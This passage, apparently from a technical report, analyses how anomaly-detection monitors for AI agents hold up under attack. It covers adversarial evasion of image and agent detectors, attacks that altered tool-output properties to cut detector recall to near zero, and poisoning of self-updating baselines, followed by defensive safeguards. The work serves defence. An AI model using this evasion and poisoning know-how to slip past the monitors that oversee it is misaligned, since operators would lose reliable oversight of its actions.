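On the five payments, $f$ peaks at about 0.50 and the cut-off is 0.45. Raising the cut-off by just over 0.05 would reject every possible payment, yet guarantee protection only against shifts of about 0.2 days, or five hours. A less cautious certificate would reject less of the accepted space, but any guarantee of this kind turns some of that space into a buffer, and normal runs in the buffer raise alarms.

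### When a small distance is a large change

The same inequality also helps the adversary. If the detector accepts an honest run by a margin $m$, it must accept everything within the certified distance of that run.

Suppose the monitor encodes each payment as a text embedding, and the forged payment lies 0.05 from an honest one because they differ in only a few digits of the account number. With $\|w\| = 0.6$ and a width of 1, their values of $f$ can differ by at most 0.03. Any threshold that accepts the honest payment by a margin of more than 0.03 also accepts the forged one. To separate them, the operator would have to place the threshold between their two scores, and would then reject other honest payments that score slightly lower. If the two embeddings are identical, no threshold can separate them.

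Distance in the feature space is thus a poor measure of how much an action has changed. Changing a few digits in the payment details can send £1,180 to a different person and barely move the embedding, while rewording the confirmation email might move it much further without affecting anyone. Salehi and colleagues describe a similar problem with images, which can be close together pixel by pixel but far apart in a learned representation. They also note that a one-pixel shift can produce a high reconstruction error, even in an autoencoder that reconstructs normal images perfectly.

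Small distances have a natural meaning for images, because a viewer still sees the same picture if no pixel changes by more than a few per cent. A certificate for all such changes therefore covers inputs that people would treat alike. Tool calls have no equivalent. They are discrete, so an adversary can only replace a payment with another possible payment, not move it by 0.52 in an arbitrary direction. The nearest harmful payment may be much closer than 0.52. The certificate is still true in that case, but the operator can't tell from it which account numbers it covers. Where an argument has a limited set of possible values, the operator could find out directly by scoring the same call with each of them.

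### Image detectors under attack

Most measurements of evasion come from images. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, tested seven detectors based on autoencoders. Each was trained on a single class, such as the digit 8, and had to flag images of the other classes. They used eight attacks, including two designed with full knowledge of the defence the paper proposes.

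The table gives the mean AUROC of the simplest autoencoder. In the attacks shown, the adversary knew the detector's weights but could change each pixel by at most about 10% of the brightness range for digits and 3% for small photographs.

| Images | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, Lo and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.964 | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.706 |
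| Clothing | 0.892 | 0.088 | 0.368 | 0.613 |
| Small photographs | 0.550 | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.246 |
| Industrial defects | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.243 |
| Surveillance video | 0.523 | 0.034 | 0.168 | 0.223 |

One detector had an AUROC of 0.051, meaning that it nearly always rated altered anomalies as more normal than altered normal images. Without a defence, the other six detectors scored only between 0.056 and 0.295 on digits.

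These attacks also changed the normal images to make them look strange. An attacker usually controls only their own runs, so the figures overstate the effect of evasion alone. They better fit an attacker who can also flood the review queue with false alarms. The last three rows are hard to interpret because the detectors were weak even without an attack.

*Adversarial training*, the standard remedy for image classifiers, trains a model on altered images. A one-class detector can train only on altered normal images, since it has no anomalies to alter. Lo and colleagues combined adversarial training with a defence called PrincipaLS, which relies on the fact that a novelty detector needs to store information only about normal examples. Before the autoencoder reconstructs an image, PrincipaLS replaces the compressed version with a combination of a few patterns learned in training. An adversary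 can change how much of each pattern appears, but not the patterns themselves. A detector trained on 8s therefore tends to reconstruct an altered image of another digit as an 8, and the large error reveals the anomaly.

On digits, this raised the AUROC under attack to between 0.60 and 0.74 for all seven detectors. It also slightly improved the result without an attack, from 0.964 to 0.973. The two attacks designed with the defence in mind did no better than the ordinary one, which is encouraging, but a better attack might still exist. In agent monitoring, discarding information limits what an adversary can exploit but also what the detector can notice, as happened with vendor look-ups in the small Deep SVDD network.

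Keeping the detector secret helped more on digits than on small photographs. When the adversary designed the images to fool a different detector, the undefended autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.79 on digits and 0.23 on the photographs.

### Guarantees for out-of-distribution detection

Testing a detector against known attacks gives only an upper bound on its robustness, since a stronger attack may lower the result. A proof gives a lower bound. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports both bounds for image classifiers that use their own confidence as the measure of normality.

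One of their examples is a photograph of a chimpanzee, given to a classifier that knows ten classes, none of them apes. A standard method for out-of-distribution detection correctly assigns it low confidence. After a hardly visible change of at most 1% of the brightness range per pixel, the same classifier is highly confident. Their own model, trained with a method called GOOD, provably keeps its confidence in every class below 22.7% for all changes of that size. (Complete uncertainty would be 10%.)

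The proof uses *interval bound propagation*, which follows a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. If the inputs to a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ lie between $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$, the upper limit on its output before the activation function is

$$\max(W, 0)\,\overline{z} + \min(W, 0)\,\underline{z} + b.$$

A unit's output is highest when the inputs with positive weights are at their highest and those with negative weights are at their lowest, and it is lowest in the opposite case. A unit that computes $2a - b$ from two inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 therefore has an output between 0.7 and 1.3. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence that holds for every permitted change to the image.

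The limits can be much too wide because the method doesn't track how values are related. If two units both output $a$, their difference is always zero, but the method puts it between −0.2 and 0.2. GOOD therefore trains the network to make the limits small as well as to classify correctly. The training uses 50 million assorted images as examples of abnormal inputs, so GOOD isn't a one-class method.

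The table compares GOOD with *outlier exposure*, which trains on the same assorted images but without accounting for possible changes to them. The attacks alter only the out-of-distribution images. "Guaranteed" is a lower bound on the detector's AUROC under any permitted attack.

| Normal images | Out-of-distribution images | Method | No attack | Best attack found | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
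| House numbers | Photographs of ten kinds of object | Outlier exposure | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0 |
| | | GOOD | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | Photographs of other objects | Outlier exposure | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0 |
| | | GOOD, applied to 80% of outliers | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| | | GOOD, applied to all outliers | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Digits | Letters | Outlier exposure | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0 |
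| | | GOOD, applied to all outliers | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

The guarantee barely reduces performance when the two kinds of image are very different, as house numbers and photographs are, but reduces it much more when they are alike. The assorted images still included some from the ten normal classes, and forcing low confidence around those also lowered confidence on normal photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues reduced this effect by exempting the hardest fifth of the training outliers from the worst-case requirement.

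A test or a proof may establish little on its own. For example, GOOD's true worst-case AUROC lies between 0.03 and 0.54, so it could be anywhere from far worse than chance to about as good as chance.

*ProoD*, a later method, aims to avoid most of the trade-off. According to *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), it keeps the accuracy and ordinary detection performance of outlier exposure while guaranteeing an upper limit on confidence around out-of-distribution images. However, *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) argued that certified methods in general could not yet compete with adversarially trained models when each pixel may change by about 3%, a common size in such tests.

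*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector that protects an image classifier against changes up to a size the user declares. Protecting against larger changes requires rejecting a wider band of inputs, which increases false alarms. With an adversarially trained classifier, raising the protected size from 0.05 to 0.5 left the detection rate at about 99% but increased false alarms on unaltered images from 4% to 32%. If 2% of inputs were attacks, precision would fall from about 0.34 to about 0.06. The detection rates come from tests, and the formal certificate covers only some of the detected attacks.

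GOOD requires abnormal examples and the 2026 detector requires a classifier to protect, so neither can be fitted to an agent's normal runs alone. Both also assume that a small numerical change to an input preserves its meaning, which is not true of account numbers.

### What happened when attackers adapted to agent monitors

Dang's firewall, which allows only tool calls that follow moves in a log of normal runs, provides some evidence about actions. Dang built 1,000 attack sequences by attaching known data-theft steps to ordinary openings. Only 14 followed permitted moves throughout, and the limits on arguments blocked all 14. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of attacks that follow permitted moves extends to 23%.

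Knowing more about the firewall helped the adversary only slightly. An adversary with access to 90% of the normal runs succeeded in 0.8% of attempts. One who could see whether the firewall allowed or blocked 100 calls could reconstruct 88% of the permitted moves, including those that led to every high-value tool, but succeeded in only 1.2% of attempts. Most of the protection therefore came from the limits on arguments, and little came from keeping the order of calls secret.

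Some of those limits were weaker than others. Attacks that replaced words with synonyms evaded the embedding check on free text 18% of the time, although the check had blocked about 98% of altered text in the test with 100 observed decisions. The difference suggests that a block rate measured on some alterations may not carry over to others. Dang concludes that the defence ultimately has to rely on exact lists of permitted values for sensitive arguments.

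The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift failed more severely because they relied heavily on one property of the text that tools return. Attackers in this setting write some of that text, so they can change the property without changing what the agent does. The table shows recall before and after such a change, with the thresholds fixed.

| Detector | Recall before | Recall after |
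|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on behaviour and tool counts | 0.771 | 0.033 |
| Recurrent network on the sequence of tools | 0.682 | 0.000 |
| Detector based on embeddings of each step | 0.796 | 0.531 |

All three detectors learned from labelled attacks, so this isn't direct evidence about one-class monitors. Abbasi and colleagues also tested only how the changes affected the scores, and some of the altered attacks might no longer have worked on the agent. Still, the detectors had probably learned an accidental feature of how the benchmark's data were generated. On AgentDojo, the same property was weakly associated with the opposite label, and changing it slightly raised the logistic regression's recall.

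A one-class monitor could have a related weakness, even though it would not learn that attacks have a particular value of this property. If the property varies widely in normal runs and contributes a lot to the novelty score, an attacker could offset something strange elsewhere in the run by bringing the property close to its usual value. A detector that adds up many deviations is more exposed to this than one that checks each deviation against its own limit.

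### What each defence costs in false alarms

The simplest response is to tighten the region, but in high dimensions this moves the boundary very little. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the earlier detector that accepts a ball around 1,000 independent bell-curve measurements has a radius of 32.8. Doubling the false-positive rate to 10% reduces the radius to 32.5 and removes over 99.9% of the volume. Yet an adversary outside the ball has to move a run only about 0.26 further to get in, roughly a quarter of one measurement's standard deviation.

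A better-shaped region can help more. For the invoice agent with matching counts, replacing the separate ranges with the rule "as many payments as look-ups" removes 90 of the 100 accepted combinations. The rule adds no false alarms as long as honest runs follow it.

If the operator runs several detectors and raises an alarm when any of them flags an input, the adversary has to evade all of them at once. But false alarms also accumulate across detectors, as they do over the steps of a run. To keep the total false alarm rate at or below 5% with two detectors, however much their false alarms overlap, the operator has to limit each to 2.5%, which lowers the recall of both.

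Combining detectors helps more when they miss different attacks. In Dang's structured workflows, 0.8% of attacks got past both Praetor and Aegis, compared with about 0.4% if their misses had been independent. The combination was still a clear improvement. Two detectors that use the same encoding would probably miss many more of the same attacks, as the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors did in Johnston and colleagues' experiments.

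Removing features that outsiders can alter prevents one form of evasion, but the detector may rely heavily on those features. When Abbasi and colleagues removed the two features based on the property that attackers could change, the AUROC of their behaviour-only detector fell by 0.11 to 0.22 in domains it had not been trained on. A weaker detector would generally raise more false alarms at the same recall. But some of the lost performance was never dependable, because an attacker could have removed it at will.

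If a sensitive argument is checked against an exact list of allowed values, an unlisted value can't pass by being close to a legitimate one. The false-positive rate is easy to predict, since every legitimate value that isn't on the list raises an alarm. Suppose 30 of 1,000 legitimate payments go to accounts the agent has never paid before. A list of past accounts flags all 30, a false-positive rate of 3%.

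Comparing the bank account on each payment with the vendor register raises fewer false alarms and also catches money sent to the wrong supplier. If the register is out of date for 5 of the 1,000 payments, the check raises 5 false alarms, or 0.5%. The forger has to get the register changed to pass the check, and the company can require a second person to approve any change of bank details.

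## When the normal region is updated from data an attacker can influence

A normal region goes out of date as the agent's work changes. When Dang replaced 20% of an agent's tools without updating the firewall's list of permitted moves, 24% of harmless tasks failed. Refitting the region to recent runs would fix this, but outsiders influence those runs. If the monitor learns from every run it accepts, an outsider who influences accepted runs can affect what it accepts later.

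In *poisoning*, an attacker influences the training data to move the normal region, whereas evasion leaves the region unchanged. The region also moves under benign drift, but only because the agent's work has changed.

Suppose the invoice agent's average payment rises from £1,000 to £1,300 over a year. Paper may have become more expensive, or a supplier may have padded its bills a little more each month so that a much larger bill would eventually look ordinary. The payment log could be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires information from outside the log.

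### How far accepted runs can move a ball

Consider a very simple detector that updates itself. It accepts a run if its encoding $x$ lies within a fixed radius $r$ of a centre $c$, which is the average of $n$ earlier runs. It then adds the accepted run to the average, so the new centre is

$$c' = c + \frac{x - c}{n+1}.$$

An accepted run is at most $r$ from the centre, so it moves the centre by at most $r/(n+1)$. The next one moves it by at most $r/(n+2)$, and so on. After $i$ accepted runs, the total movement is at most

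$$r\left(\frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i}\right) \le r \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

The attacker's effort therefore grows exponentially with the distance, a result Nelson and Joseph published in 2006. Each honest run also counts for less as the log grows, so the detector adapts more slowly to real changes in the work.

An operator can keep the detector responsive by holding the training set at a fixed size. If each new run replaces an old run of average value, every accepted run can move the centre by $r/n$, no matter how many came before it. The table compares the two designs for $n = 1{,}000$.

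| Distance moved | Accepted runs needed, growing log | Accepted runs needed, fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | about 19,100 | 3,000 |

Replacing a randomly chosen run gives the same linear movement on average. A sliding window that always drops the oldest run can move faster, because it drops the runs furthest behind. In the worst case, moving the first radius takes about 700 runs and each later one about 500.

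### An attacker who controls part of the data

These figures assume that every new run comes from the attacker. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, also analyse the case where honest runs arrive too. Their detector is the ball above, which is the extreme case of SVDD in which every training run has equal weight. Their results carry over to kernels. They assume that the detector starts from clean data, that its radius never changes and that the average of honest runs stays at the original centre. The attacker knows the detector exactly but can only add runs, not alter old ones.

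Let $q$ be the attacker's share of new runs (Kloft and Laskov write it as $\nu$, but it is unrelated to the SVM's $\nu$). Suppose the centre has already moved a distance $D$. With a training set of fixed size, an attacker's run pushes it at most $r/n$ further, while an honest run pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The two effects balance when $qr = (1-q)D$, which gives

$$D = r\,\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

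The expected movement never exceeds this limit, however long the attack lasts. The limit is about 5% of the radius if the attacker controls 5% of the runs, 25% if they control 20%, and 100% if they control 50%. A larger training set delays the movement but doesn't change the limit.

Suppose the invoice monitor accepts payments within £600 of an average of £1,000. A supplier that accounts for 5% of payments can raise the upper limit from £1,600 to about £1,632. But if the operator fits a separate region for each supplier, which might seem more precise, each supplier controls all the data for its own region and can raise its upper limit indefinitely.

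The calculation also assumes that the detector accepts every honest run. In practice, as the ball moves, some honest runs fall outside it and stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that returns the centre to its starting point if the false-positive rate on honest runs exceeds a cap $\alpha$. If honest runs are also spread symmetrically around the original centre along the direction of the attack, the expected movement is at most

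$$r\,\frac{q + \alpha(1-q)}{(1-q)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With a 5% share and a cap of 0.5%, this is 5.8% of the radius, compared with 5.3% if no honest run is ever rejected. To apply the rule, the operator has to know which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-positive rate, and only then updating the detector.

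Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at a research institute and on 69 examples of 20 known attacks. When the attacker controlled all new data, replacing between 2% and 35% of a 250-request training set was enough to get an attack accepted. In this test, each new request replaced the most similar old one. They had expected that rule to be safer because it keeps the training set varied, but in simulations the centre still moved linearly, and faster with more measurements.

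With partial control, the formula predicted that attackers would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. The simulation results were close to these predictions. The attack predicted to need 15.2% failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, and the one predicted to need 5.5% failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. A 0.5% cap on false positives was loose enough not to interrupt normal operation.

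The required shares were this low because all 20 attacks were outside the boundary by at most 18% of the radius. For an attack a full radius outside, the attacker would need to supply half the traffic. A 5% share may be hard to reach on a busy website, but for an agent that handles 20 invoices a day, it is one invoice a day.

### What ν does for a contaminated training set

The log may also contain an attack or an unnoticed fault before the first fit. The one-class SVM's $\nu$ limits how many training runs the SVM leaves out, but which runs it leaves out depends on how unusual they are, not on whether they contain an attack or fault.

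Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the training runs are nearly identical bad runs, far from everything else. If the SVM leaves them all out, each has the maximum weight of $1/(\nu n)$, so their combined weight is $\varepsilon/\nu$. With a Gaussian kernel, they have a similarity of about 1 to each other and about 0 to the other runs, so $f$ is also about $\varepsilon/\nu$ there. They can stay outside only if this is below the cut-off:

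$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\nu} < \rho.$$

The cut-off $\rho$ is less than 1, often much less, so $\varepsilon$ has to be well below $\nu$. In the earlier example of five payment delays, with $\nu = 0.5$ and a width of 2.5 days, the payment after 10 days made up a fifth of the data. The SVM excluded it because $0.2/0.5 = 0.40$ is below the cut-off of 0.45. A second payment after 10 days raises the ratio to 0.67. After refitting, the cut-off is 0.43 and the region includes delays of 9.8 to 10 days as well as 0 to 3. The SVM now accepts both odd payments, even though they are only a third of the data, which is less than $\nu$ appears to allow for. Setting $\nu$ therefore helps much more against scattered errors than against a repeated attack or a bad habit.

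A higher $\nu$ would exclude larger clusters, but it would also exclude more honest runs. There is also no quick way to find the best set of runs to leave out. *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that fitting a one-class SVM while discarding a fixed number of outliers is NP-complete. An ordinary one-class SVM is fast to fit because it solves an easier problem, in which excluded runs still affect the boundary.

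*RoCA* (2025) also criticises this kind of allowance, arguing that it makes the boundary too lenient to separate normal from abnormal examples. It describes two alternatives. One is to train a model, give the examples it flags as suspicious a weight of zero, and train again. The other is to treat those examples as probable anomalies and learn from them too. Both depend on the first model flagging the bad examples, which is least likely when they are common.

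Experiments on industrial data are somewhat more favourable to the SVM. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) trained eleven detectors on normal data from a water-treatment test plant, then added recorded attacks amounting to 1–10% of the training set. The one-class SVM and isolation forest remained relatively stable. Detectors based on distance or local density deteriorated most, as one would expect if a single attack in the log can make similar attacks look normal. Performance on clean data did not predict which detectors would remain stable.

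These results probably understate the danger. Ozbek and colleagues set the thresholds on clean, labelled data, which an operator with a contaminated log may not have. They also chose the added attacks at random or by closeness to the average normal reading, and did not optimise them against a particular detector.

### When the calibration runs are contaminated

If bad runs get into the calibration set, the monitor usually raises too few alarms. The earlier monitor, with 199 calibration runs and a 1% target, raises an alarm when at most one calibration score is at least as high as the new run's. If two of the 199 runs are unnoticed forgeries with very high scores, a new run has to score higher than at least one of them to raise an alarm.

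*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that the false-positive rate stays below its target as long as the bad runs tend to score higher than normal ones, though recall is lower. An adversary could add runs with low scores to pull the threshold down and cause more false alarms. The paper's bound implies that this effect is small if the detector is clean. Even if 20 of the 199 runs are bad, the false-positive rate for a 1% target is at most about 1.1%.

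If the calibration set is already clean, deleting the two highest-scoring of 199 runs to remove possible contamination raises the expected false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5%. Bashari and colleagues recommend having people label the highest-scoring runs, perhaps 50 of them, and deleting only those they find to be bad.

### Safeguards for updating

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how a poisoned baseline affects a monitor for language-model agents. The shifts that Abbasi and colleagues list in their audit, such as unseen kinds of anomaly and a new prompt style, affect the test runs but not the training runs. Dang warns that a patient adversary could gradually contaminate the log, but treats this as out of scope. The case for the following safeguards therefore rests on the theory above and on evidence from other fields.

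The most direct safeguard is to train only on runs that someone has verified. The invoice company could wait until the accounts department has reconciled a payment with the supplier before adding the run to the log. This delays every update, and it protects the region only against problems that reconciliation would reveal, which did not include the double payments in the earlier example.

Automatic cleaning requires less work. Kloft and Laskov describe a method by Cretu and colleagues that fits many small models to different parts of the log and discards runs that some of the models flag as anomalous. Models fitted to other weeks would flag an incident confined to one week. The method can filter out small amounts of accidental contamination, but it would keep runs showing a habit that appears every week.

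Another option is to compare the updated region with an older one. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), a draft proposal for a monitoring standard, requires a long-term baseline, ideally covering 90 days, and a short-term one covering 24 hours. A large difference between them is a warning sign. The draft reports no experiments. If the 90-day window also moves forward, the formula for partial control implies that an attacker with a steady share of the runs would push both averages towards the same limit. The long-term average would take longer to reach it, but once it did, the comparison would no longer show a difference.

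A reference region frozen at a fixed date avoids this problem, because the operator can measure the total movement since then. Legitimate drift will eventually trigger the warning too, and someone then has to decide whether to move the reference. Sharif also proposes comparing each agent with others that do similar work. This helps if the attacker can't reach the other agents, but a supplier may send invoices to many of them.

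Limiting how far each update can move the region gives other checks more time to uncover the fraud. If a weekly update can move the centre by at most 2% of the radius, an attacker needs at least 50 weeks to move it by a full radius. The limit also slows adaptation to legitimate changes, such as when the company starts buying from Japan.

An operator could also let only runs within half the radius enter the training set automatically, and have a person check the rest. This would halve the movement that unchecked runs can cause. It works best with few measurements. With many, almost every normal run lies close to the edge of the ball, so a person would have to check almost all of them.

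People also need to review some of the runs the monitor rejects. A monitor that learns only from accepted runs never learns that the three-branch run is harmless. It can also become stricter over time. If the operator resets the threshold each round to flag 5% of the runs still accepted, after ten rounds the region contains only about 60% of normal runs, even if the work hasn't changed.

In Dang's test with replaced tools, reviewers approved 350 new sequences, and one update then cut the failure rate on harmless tasks to 3.8%. Dang estimates that the review takes 8.75 hours of an analyst's time, or 90 seconds per sequence. The test did not include an attacker, and 90 seconds may not be enough to spot a forged invoice.

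Approving a run can also permit more than the reviewer intended. If the monitor checks calls in windows of three, approving the three-branch run also lets through a run with thirty payments. The reviewer could instead approve a rule that allows several payments as long as each goes to an account that a look-up returned. Accepted runs can't loosen that rule, because the monitor doesn't learn it from them.
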